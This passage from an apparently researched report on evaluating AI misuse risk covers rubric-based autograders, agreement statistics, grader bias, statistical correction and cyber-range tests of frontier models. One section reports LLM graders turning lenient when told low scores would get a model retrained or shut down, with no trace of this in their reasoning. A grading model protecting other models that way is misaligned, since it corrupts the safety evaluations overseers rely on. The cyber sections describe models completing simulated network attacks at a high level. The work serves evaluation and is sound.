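The plain rubric has the lowest error on three sets and is practically tied on the essays, which supports the paper's title. The headline result, that the plain rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, instead compares stronger graders with weaker ones when both use the plain rubric. On TwistDNA, the error fell from 12.9% with the small model GPT-4.1 nano to 3.8% with GPT-4.1. On HarmBench, it fell from 34.6% with Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, to 9.8%. Those gains come from using a better model, not from using the plain rubric in place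 of the elaborate methods.

Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts fitted the artificial answers too closely and didn't carry over to real ones. The methods may also have malfunctioned. On TwistDNA, four models had the same error, 18.8%, with the optimised prompt, which suggests that the prompt pushed nearly every run towards the same score. The rewritten rubric also produced almost identical errors for four models on HarmBench. The study is good evidence against these automatic methods but weaker evidence against careful rubric design in general, since the plain method already used rubrics that experts had designed with care.

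Splitting the rubric did help weaker graders. On BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 rubric items, grading item by item cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. Some recent benchmarks use the method with stronger graders too. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a set of 149 tasks on adapting published laboratory procedures, presents each criterion to the grader separately, so that the verdict depends on that criterion alone. Scores from two grader models didn't differ significantly. An evaluator with a long rubric could reasonably test both methods on a few dozen expert-graded answers and keep the one with the lower error.

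### What automated grading costs

Grading the 48 BioTAQ answers with GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost about $0.16. A human grader took four hours and cost $240, 1,500 times as much. The cost ratio was about the same for a batch of 47 essays, which cost $0.19 to grade with the model and $300 with a person. RAND paid its human graders $60 an hour. At the rates of an online crowdworking platform, the ratio would be closer to 400.

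Dev and colleagues recruited three nonexperts to grade the essays and three to grade BioTAQ, but none for the other two sets. The essay graders were administrative assistants, and the biology graders were research assistants with no more than introductory college biology. The nonexperts' error was 15.9% on the essays and 18.7% on BioTAQ, higher than GPT-4.1's on both, but the difference on BioTAQ was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. The study supports using an autograder in place of untrained graders. Misuse evaluators mostly want to replace experts, but the study used experts' scores only as the standard for judging the other graders.

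The cost ratio also leaves out the work of writing the rubric and producing the expert grades needed to validate the autograder. Once those exist, grading is almost free. BioTAQ's grading costs a third of a cent per answer, so grading an answer ten times, as AISI does, would cost about three cents. Grading long plans would cost several times more, but still very little compared with an expert's time.

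*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models that return only a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. One of them, Jev, judged 5,003 answer-criterion pairs for about six cents. Ordinary language models cost 16 to 325 times as much and were significantly more accurate in only a few of the comparisons.

The same study found that where Jev was most confident and wrong, ordinary language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Even each company's more expensive models repeated the errors. The material was essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, so the rate may differ for attack plans. Even so, adding graders from other companies, which AISI suggests to avoid bias, will probably catch fewer mistakes than one would hope. When grading costs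 cents, most of the remaining expense is in finding the errors that all the graders share.

### How far "parity with experts" goes

BioTAQ comes from an earlier RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The study used an autograder to score 11 models on biological knowledge and on instructions for common laboratory techniques. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored highest. The study also reports that the autograder matched human experts, a stronger claim than any in the 2026 comparison.

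Persaud and colleagues call this result preliminary and say a firm conclusion needs a more rigorous study. Parity here means scoring answers equally well with their rubrics, which doesn't show that the rubrics captured what matters. They name two weaknesses, clarity and the sequence of steps. The second is serious for a laboratory plan. An autograder that checks items off a list can confirm that every step is present but miss that two are in the wrong order.

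The answers were probably also easy to grade. Dev and colleagues report that three biologists with doctorates graded the 48 answers, all of which came from Mistral-7B, a small open model. Graders can easily fail an answer that leaves out half the steps. AISI's autograder misgraded fluent answers that almost met a requirement, and stronger models write more of those. Parity on Mistral's answers is therefore weak evidence of parity on answers from a current frontier model.

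The later study also does not establish whether GPT-4.1 grades as well as the experts. GPT-4.1's 12% error on this set is its distance from the average of the three experts. Judging parity would require comparing that error with each expert's distance from the other two.

### Where the expertise sits

If a cheap model can apply a rubric about as well as an expensive one, most of the expertise must be in the rubric. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. A frontier model read the published examination papers once and extracted a rubric for each question, including the official answer where there was one. Two cheaper models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, then answered every question and graded all the answers three times.

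Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of grader explained 0.2%. Frontier models gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones.

Lin then removed the criteria and score levels from the rubric for 12 of the questions but kept the official answer. The graders were just as reliable, scoring 0.89 on a measure that equals 1 when graders are interchangeable, against 0.88 with the full rubric. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability dropped to 0.63 and the scores they gave rose by 7% of full marks. The graders did best on questions they could solve themselves, such as one in mathematics. On the others, they had nothing to check against, and extra reasoning effort began to matter.

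For misuse testing, this suggests that experts should spend more time on writing a very good reference answer and less on finely wording the score levels. Examining boards had already written the reference answers for most of Lin's questions, but for a misuse task an expert has to write one from scratch. Experts also have to make judgements about the scale. AISI's threshold of 5 and its link between requirements and chances of success came from a small set of experts, and Pencharz and colleagues would prefer a larger group's consensus.

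No human marked the answers in Lin's study, so it shows only that models agree with one another, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that models can agree and all be wrong. The graders also barely distinguished between the six sets of essays, whose scores differed by no more than 4% of full marks whether the graders had a detailed rubric, an official answer or neither. The essays may have been equally good. A laboratory plan has more checkable content than an essay, but the two are similar in length and in how many forms a good answer can take.

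As a simple check, Lin also had the graders mark an empty answer sheet, which should get zero, and a sheet of official answers, which should get nearly full marks. The empty sheet scored zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99%. An evaluator copying this check could add a third sheet containing an expert's plan with one required detail made vague. AISI's autograder would probably have scored that plan too high, and the evaluators would have learned that it was lenient before grading any real answers.

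### Valid answers that the rubric leaves out

A laboratory task often has many published solutions. If a plan uses a valid approach that isn't in the rubric, the autograder gives it a low score, as Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge. Early exit makes this worse because the autograder stops at the unlisted choice. If that choice comes near the start, a plan that would work may score 1 or 2.

In a misuse test, this error is dangerous because it makes a capable model look safe. It may also become more common as models improve, since a stronger model is more likely to find a route that the experts didn't think of. The obvious remedy is for experts to list every route they can, which Pencharz and colleagues consider necessary for now but very time-consuming.

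Law examiners have the same problem, and their students can appeal. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) finds that automated grading is least validated where examination law is most demanding, including on credit for defensible alternative solutions and on follow-on errors, where one early mistake affects everything after it. Nagl proposes rubrics that credit alternative paths, evidence checked in code, and an examiner who reads every script. Misuse evaluators can't adopt the last of these, because reading every answer would cancel the saving from automated grading. Checking evidence in code would be useful to them, since AISI's autograder occasionally credited information that wasn't in the answer. Evaluators could require the autograder to quote the passage that meets each requirement, and use a simple program to confirm that the passage exists.

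*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, is more pessimistic, arguing that rubric criteria have nothing to anchor them when a task has many valid outputs. It cites a study of expert legal tasks in which choosing the better of two answers worked much better than scoring each against a rubric. In misuse testing, however, knowing that one plan is better than another doesn't show whether either would work. Comparing each plan with an expert's plan of known quality would partly solve this.

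The survey's argument is also too strong for laboratory plans. Different routes to the same result have to accomplish many of the same things, so experts can often write a requirement that says what a step must achieve without fixing the method. The autograder then has to judge whether an unfamiliar method would achieve it. AISI's autograder couldn't check facts, and Lin's graders became less reliable when they had to supply the knowledge themselves. Requirements that name specific methods are easy to apply but miss other valid routes. For now, it seems best to name methods where experts know of only a few and use general requirements elsewhere.

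Evaluators can also measure how much a rubric misses. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, asked scientists to assess AI-written papers that followed up their own work. Its researchers then calculated

rubric coverage = expert criticisms that at least one rubric item addresses / all expert criticisms

Agreement between the automated and expert verdicts was measured separately, using only the criticisms that the rubric covered. Low coverage means the rubric needs more items, and low agreement on covered points means the grader is misapplying the rubric.

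AISI's check on the petunia plans could find only the second kind of fault, because its experts kept to the rubric and saw only high-scoring answers. To find missing routes, experts would also have to read some low-scoring answers and judge for themselves whether the plans would work. Whenever evaluators add a route to the rubric, they need to regrade the stored answers from earlier models. Otherwise, a newer model may seem to have improved only because the rubric changed.

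## Checking the automated grader against experts

Evaluators usually check an autograder by having experts grade some of the same answers and comparing the scores. How accurate it seems depends on the statistic they choose, because an autograder can rank answers in nearly the right order while giving most of them the wrong score.

### Four measures of agreement

The obvious measure for pass/fail grades is the share of answers on which the grader and the experts agree, but it is misleading when most answers fail. Suppose experts pass 10 of 100 plans. A grader that fails every plan agrees with them 90% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

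κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of plans on which the grader and the experts actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each of them passes a plan. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the grader that fails everything, p_o and p_e are both 0.90, so kappa is 0. A grader that passes 10 plans, 5 of which the experts also passed, agrees with the experts on 90 plans too, but its chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

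Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 grader models from nine companies on about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, the graders' kappas were 0.34 to 0.41 below their agreement rates. Chance can explain only part of this gap, although the paper attributes the gap to chance and equates 85% agreement on this set with a kappa of about 0.48. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement rate leaves out. Kappa is still the better figure to report, as long as the evaluator says which answers went into it.

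Scores on a scale need other measures. In this invented example, an expert and an autograder score five plans out of 100:

| Plan | Expert | Autograder |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 44 |
| B | 30 | 54 |
| C | 40 | 64 |
| D | 50 | 74 |
| E | 60 | 84 |

Spearman correlation measures ranking agreement, meaning whether two graders put the answers in the same order. Here it is 1, the maximum. Mean error, the average distance that RAND used to compare grading methods, is 24 points. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures absolute agreement in the form used here. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

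ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + leftover variance)

For the five plans, this is 250 / (250 + 288 + 0) = 0.46. The autograder ranks the plans in exactly the same order as the expert, but the absolute agreement between their scores is poor. If a plan needed 40 points to count as dangerous, the expert would flag three plans and the autograder would flag all five.

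The ICC also depends on which answers the evaluator picks. If the expert's scores had been spread evenly from 0 to 76, the same 24-point gap would have given an ICC of 0.76, although the grader would be no better. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a published study for treating a low reliability figure as proof that a model couldn't grade, when the figure was partly due to the choice of samples. Evaluators should therefore report the mean error and its direction alongside any correlation.

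### A grader that ranks better than it scores

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which need no autograder, and analysed the results with item response theory, which accounts for each question's difficulty. GPT-4o-mini graded the other two measures from 0 to 100. The defense score measures how well a model keeps to its restrictions, and the harm score measures how usable its help is when it does help.

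Three experts in chemical and biological safety then graded 50 of the defense transcripts and 50 of the harm responses. They didn't see which model had written each one or what grade the autograder had given it.

| | Defense | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another, ICC | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Autograder with the experts' average, Spearman | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Autograder with the experts' average, ICC | 0.51 | 0.51 |
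| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Autograder's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Difference | +23.8 | +18.4 |

One expert was stricter than the other two, but a more generous panel wouldn't have closed the gap. Even the most generous expert gave an average defense score of 62.9, almost 20 points below the autograder's.

An inflated defense score makes a model look safer than it is. If a developer required an average of 70 on these transcripts, they would pass on the autograder's scores but fail on the experts' scores. An inflated harm score makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which could lead a developer to restrict it needlessly but is less likely to let a dangerous model through.

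The averages understate the problem with defense scores. On transcripts that most of the experts called safe, the autograder's median excess was 3.5 points, but on those they called unsafe it was 46.0. For harm the pattern was reversed, with a median excess of 31.7 points on safe responses and 2.3 on unsafe ones. The autograder rarely gives low scores, which would explain both results. On defense, a low score is the warning sign, so the autograder misses warnings. On harm, it scores harmless answers too close to dangerous ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

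Subtracting a constant from every defense score wouldn't fix this. If the constant were 23.8 points, the typical unsafe transcript would still score about 22 points too high, and the typical safe one would score about 20 points too low. The groups are small, since the 50 transcripts are split among three, but the differences between them are large.

Jin and colleagues accept that the scores don't measure absolute risk and use them only to rank models. This is sensible, but the evidence for the rankings is weaker than it looks. The correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 measure how well the autograder orders individual transcripts and responses. A model's average over hundreds of items is usually more reliable because random errors cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove errors that favour particular models. Checking the ranking of models directly would take enough expert grades for each model, and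 50 items shared among twelve models is only about four each.

The harm score shows some evidence of such errors. Jin and colleagues had five other models regrade 360 responses. GPT-4o-mini scored GPT models 7.9 points above the other graders' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other companies' models. This is a big effect, because the harm scores of all twelve models lie within 8.6 points of one another. If we take six points off each GPT model, GPT-5.4 drops from fifth most harmful to ninth. Oddly, GPT-4o-mini's higher scores make its own family look more dangerous, because a high harm score is bad. The defense ranking is more reliable, because GPT-4o-mini's order of the models has a correlation of 0.99 with the other graders' order.

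The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was released in July 2024 and was also weaker than many of the twelve models it graded, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Norman and colleagues also tested it on JudgeBench, where the grader has to pick the correct one of two answers. Its kappa was 0.33, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, and it changed its verdict on 38% of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. A weak grader can do well if it has a good reference answer to check against, as Lin found with examination questions. But FUSE's harm rubric gives only general levels, such as "textbook level" and "operational", so the grader has to supply much of the knowledge itself.

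A stronger grader would probably help, but another cheap one might not. On average, the five alternatives scored responses only a few points lower than GPT-4o-mini did. If that also holds for the responses the experts graded, the alternatives' scores would be well above the experts' scores too.

### The limit set by expert disagreement

No grader can match experts perfectly when the experts differ among themselves. Jin and colleagues put the limit at the level of agreement between experts. The real limit is somewhat higher, because an average of several experts is more reliable than any one of them. If k experts have an ICC of r, even a perfect grader's correlation with their average would be only about

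√( k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) )

With three experts and an ICC of 0.85, that comes to 0.97. The autograder's 0.63 on harm is far below this, so expert disagreement explains very little of the shortfall.

The experts disagreed more about innovation, the part of the harm score that covers how far a response goes beyond public sources. Their average marks for it were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25. A misuse evaluator would most want a reliable standard for this part, because it is the closest to uplift, but the disagreement makes the experts' marks least reliable here.

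Autograders did much better in a study of law and finance. In *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at Scale AI had professionals write 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 rubric items each. On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three autograders marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each item. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. The autograders o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at about 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so at 0.54.

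By this measure, the better autograders were as good as a second expert. PRBench's kappa of 0.60 would look mediocre without the expert figure for comparison. On FUSE's defense verdicts (safe, borderline or unsafe), the autograder's kappa with the experts was only slightly lower, at 0.52, but it fell short of the 0.71 the experts reached with one another. The difference between the two benchmarks is probably due partly to their rubrics, since PRBench's items are separate yes/no statements written to be objective, while FUSE graders give a mark out of 25 on broad qualities.

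An autograder that matches the experts' kappa isn't necessarily a safe replacement for them. Suppose an expert passes 50 of 100 rubric items and two graders each disagree with the expert on 20. One wrongly passes 10 and wrongly fails 10, so its total is still 50. The other wrongly passes 20, so its total is 70. Both have a kappa of 0.60. Disagreements between experts often balance out like the first grader's, at least when there are several experts to average over, but an autograder that errs in one direction will keep doing so over thousands of answers.

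### Known biases

Researchers have found several biases in autograders. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* (July 2025) lists a tendency to give higher marks to answers from the autograder's own model family, to longer answers, and to answers with particular styles or keywords. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), who describe a RAND tool for testing autograders in *Judge Reliability Harness*, add that autograders are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and tend to make things up.

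Some of these problems may be fading. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their 21 graders, although they used only one grading prompt and only compared answers in pairs. Other problems persist, and repeated grading won't reveal them. When the small model Qwen 3 8B graded the same pairs again, its verdicts were almost perfectly consistent (0.992 out of 1). But it was also the most biased of the 21 by the order of the answers, picking the one in a particular position about 69% of the time instead of 50%.

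A grader's performance on one kind of material is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench, which reflects people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Norman and colleagues advise validating a grader on at least two contrasting sets. A misuse evaluator should use their own tasks as one of these sets.

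A grader can also be stable because it misses differences between answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited answers in two ways: some edits left the quality being judged unchanged, so the verdict should have stayed the same, and others made a small change to that quality that should have changed the verdict. Graders that met a minimum standard for stability averaged 0.945 for holding steady under irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. In a misuse test, a relevant edit might remove one essential step from a plan. If the score doesn't change, the grader is responding to something other than whether the plan would work.

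Autograders also become more lenient when their instructions mention the consequences of their scores. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the instructions included a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the tested model being retrained or shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The sentence about release had the largest effect. A version of DeepSeek-R1 labeled 33.1% of borderline responses to HarmBench's harmful requests unsafe under neutral instructions, and 23.3% when that sentence was included.

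The paper counts 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, which slightly overstates the bias because the count includes comparisons with no change. The results for borderline HarmBench responses are more convincing, because all nine comparisons moved towards leniency, by 2 to 10 points. The bias would be hard to catch by reading the grader's reasoning, since a keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 explanations found no mention of the stakes. Evaluators can easily avoid the bias by not saying in the prompt that the grades will inform a release decision, which they might otherwise naturally do.

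### Separating bias from noise

When an autograder and experts disagree, the evaluator needs to know whether the autograder leans one way or is merely erratic. Kappa and the ICC don't distinguish between the two. AISI's framework does, using a regression that predicts each score from who gave it and what they were grading. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Skewed Score*. For two graders and two models, the equation is

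φ = β0 + β1 × grader + β2 × model

The grader term is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the human, and the model term is +1 or −1 for the two models. The result, φ, is a position on a hidden quality scale, which estimated cut-off points divide into the scores from 1 to 10. The gap between the autograder and the human on this scale is 2β1. If the gap is 0.7, the autograder's odds of scoring an answer above any given score are about twice the human's. For example, if the human scores 20% of answers above 5, the autograder scores about 33% above 5.

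The evaluator can add a term for each suspected bias. A term for each pairing of grader and model shows whether a grader favours models from its own family, and a term for length shows whether it rewards long answers. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term, which is useful when there are only a few dozen expert grades. The evaluator can use the same analysis to answer their main question, such as which model is more capable.

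In one example, graders agreed less than would be expected by chance. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average bias from the model's predictions, agreement rose substantially. The graders had disagreed mostly because they used the scale differently, which an evaluator can correct. If agreement had stayed low, the evaluator would have needed a better grader or a clearer rubric.

All the examples use simulated data, so the paper shows how to find a bias but doesn't measure one in a real autograder. The simplest version of its framework would have missed the worst problem in FUSE, because it gives each grader one fixed bias, and GPT-4o-mini's bias grew as the transcripts got worse. An evaluator would need to add a term that lets the bias vary with severity. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes what appears to be the same framework and extends it to reduce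 the biases it finds.

### Correcting an average with a few expert labels

An evaluator who mainly wants a model's average can often correct it without improving the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare methods for doing this, including prediction-powered inference. The autograder grades a large set of answers, and experts label a small random sample that the autograder also grades. The sample shows how far the autograder's pass rate is from the experts', and the evaluator subtracts that difference from the pass rate on the large set:

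corrected rate = autograder's rate on the large set − (autograder's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

This removes the bias on average, however bad the autograder is. The price is noise, because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the difference. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (a + b − (a − b)²)/m )

where p is the autograder's pass rate, n is the size of the large set, m is the number of expert labels, and a and b are the shares of all answers that the autograder wrongly passes and wrongly fails.

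Here are two invented cases, each with 1,000 automatically graded answers and 100 expert labels. In both, 25% of the plans are truly feasible.

| | Illustration 1: lenient grader | Illustration 2: accurate grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly passed (false positives, share of all answers) | 38% | 4% |
| Wrongly failed (false negatives, share of all answers) | 3% | 1% |
| Autograder's uncorrected pass rate | 60% | 28% |
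| Corrected rate, on average | 25% | 25% |
| Standard error, 100 expert labels alone | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Standard error, corrected autograder | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Expert labels that would give the same precision | 60 | 270 |

With the accurate grader, 100 expert labels give an estimate as precise as about 270 expert labels would alone. With the lenient grader, the estimate is only as precise as one from 60 expert labels, so the evaluator would learn more by ignoring the autograder and averaging the 100 expert labels. In these cases, an autograder whose errors are evenly balanced stops improving the estimate once it gets about 17% of answers wrong.

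Tuned versions of the method avoid that trap. The one called PPI++ starts from the experts' rate and gives the autograder a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (autograder's rate on the large set − autograder's rate on the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the autograder, and a weight of 1 gives the plain method. The best weights in the two illustrations are about 0.27 and 0.77, which reduce the standard errors to 0.041 and 0.024. The lenient grader then doesn't make the estimate less precise, but it helps only about as much as 11 extra expert labels. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the data, so the real gain would be slightly smaller. Evaluators still have little reason to use the plain method instead of the tuned one.

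The labelled answers must be a random sample of everything the autograder graded. AISI's 70% downgrade rate for the petunia plans can't be used as a correction, because it comes only from plans that the autograder had rated feasible. But a random sample can miss successes when they are rare. If 2% of plans are feasible, there is a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen plans will include none of them. The evaluator can label a larger share of the high-scoring answers and then weight the results to compensate, as long as the sample also includes some low-scoring answers.

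### Why each new model needs new labels

Expert labels would be much cheaper if a correction worked out on one model also applied to the next. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, seems to allow this:

true rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the autograder passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Both may vary even when the grader stays the same, so values measured once may not be safe to reuse.

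An autograder's sensitivity and specificity can change with the model it grades. Suppose they are 95% and 90% on an old model's plans. A new model is no more capable, and 20% of both models' plans are feasible, but the new model's infeasible plans are more fluently written, so specificity falls to 70%. The autograder now passes 43% of the new model's plans. Correcting for error with the old sensitivity and specificity gives an estimate of 39% feasible, almost twice the true share, which makes the new model appear more dangerous than it is.

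*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large shifts of this kind in real data. The paper summarises a grader's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Using one correction for both models could reverse the comparison, making the better model look worse with apparently high confidence. The correction divides by J, so a poor grader magnifies any mismatch.

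Jin and colleagues take this risk by fitting one correction curve to the experts' harm grades and applying it to all twelve models. The curve lowers the harm scores from 69–78 to 51–56, which is probably closer to what the experts would have given. But it can't remove the extra points that GPT-4o-mini gives to GPT models. A separate correction for each model would need far more labels. The spread of the defense errors implies a standard deviation of about 26 points, so four labels per model would leave a standard error of about 13 points.

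Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model and sharing a correction between models only if the values are close. This check needs expert labels for every new model, so sharing a correction saves expert time only after the grader has proved stable over several models. Until then, an evaluator should expect to collect about 100 new labels per release. At half an hour for each long plan, that is 50 hours of work, which three or four experts could finish in a few days.

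## Scoring by checkable results: cyber ranges, exploits and time horizons

Cyber tests avoid many of the problems with autograders, because a program can often check whether an attack worked. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the most common format, the evaluator hides a secret string (the flag) on a vulnerable machine, and software compares it with whatever the model submits. ExploitBench is stricter. According to MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity*, it covers 20 serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and an agent succeeds only if it makes a real copy of the browser run code of the agent's choosing. Neither test needs a rubric or a hundred new expert labels for each model.

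Scoring by checkable results still takes a lot of expert work. Someone has to build a target worth attacking, and if the score is measured in hours of human work, skilled people have to be timed as they attempt the tasks.

### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI moved on because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. It began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a mix of operating systems, realistic connections between machines and some defensive tools. An agent has to link many steps into one attack to succeed.

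One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) at AISI used it to study progress on multi-step attacks. In a note of thanks on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits a security firm with designing and building the ranges for that research. Evaluators can count completed steps as well as full solutions, so they can measure progress long before any model finishes a range.

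In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same article reports 3 successes in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while gentic.news reports 2. The discrepancy hardly matters, because ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

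AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI tested them:

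| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs put the model's true success rate at no less than about 74%, with 95% confidence, so it may still fail some of the time. AISI also found that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before, and a pass/fail score alone would not have shown it.

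AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures don't describe what the public can do with the models, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and it is hard to judge how much this helped without repeating the runs on a corrected network.

The third condition, the lack of active defenders, probably matters most, because being detected on Zero Energy had no consequences. The security firm Irregular tested some of the relevant skills separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. The improvement from failing Zero Energy to solving it every time therefore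 came with almost no improvement in evading detection, the one skill of the three that an undefended network doesn't test.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results supportive of a Critical rating for both models. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, since "hardened" covers a wide range and Zero Energy follows many good practices but has no one watching for attacks. The rating therefore depends on how well defended a target must be to count as hardened. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators add active defenders, and on this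 evidence that should come before building a larger network.

### Success depends on the budget

An agent that fails may only have run out of time or money. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in AISI's test with no time limit. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, so the same model on the same network would have scored 0 out of 12 if AISI had stopped every run after five hours. With a limit of 15.4 hours, it would have scored about 50%.

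A single score can also hide differences between models. Both versions of Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so they look equal. With a limit of 15.4 hours, fewer than half of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have succeeded, because its median was 42.6 hours. It makes more sense to report a curve:

S(b) = share of runs that succeed within budget b

An evaluator can plot the score at every budget from a single set of runs by letting each attempt use up to the largest budget and recording when it succeeds. The main caveat is that an agent told it had five hours might work differently from one told it had fifty.

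A curve of success rate against computing budget is useful for assessing misuse because attackers have different amounts of money, and a reader can look up the success rate for a lone hobbyist or an organised group. Its shape also matters for a rule-out, a finding that a model is safely below a capability threshold. If success is still rising at the largest budget tested, the evaluator knows only how the model performs at that budget. A curve that levels off well before then is better evidence of a real limit, although better tools might still raise the success rate. AISI's trends report found that in late 2024 the best software built around models raised success on programming tasks by almost 40% compared with a basic setup.

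Budgets are easiest to compare over time in tokens, but dollars give a better idea of who can afford an attack. The dollar cost of an attack can fall quickly even if the best models don't improve. In mid-2026, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber performance of the leading models of four months earlier at a fraction of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

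An attacker may also spend money on repeated attempts. If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that completes The Last Ones 30% of the time would have a 66% chance within three attempts. The formula works for one target but not for an average over many. A model that scores 30% on a set of challenges might always solve three in ten and never solve the rest, and then retrying gains nothing. In METR's software tasks, the pattern is closer to this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, when a simple model with independent runs predicted about 60%. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each task as well as the average.

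### How METR fits a time horizon

Success rates on different networks are hard to compare, so evaluators also look for a common unit of difficulty, such as the hours of human work in ARC Evals' time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR defined the 50% time horizon as the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model takes.

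To find the horizon, METR runs each model several times on tasks of known length and fits a falling curve to the results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × log₂(t)

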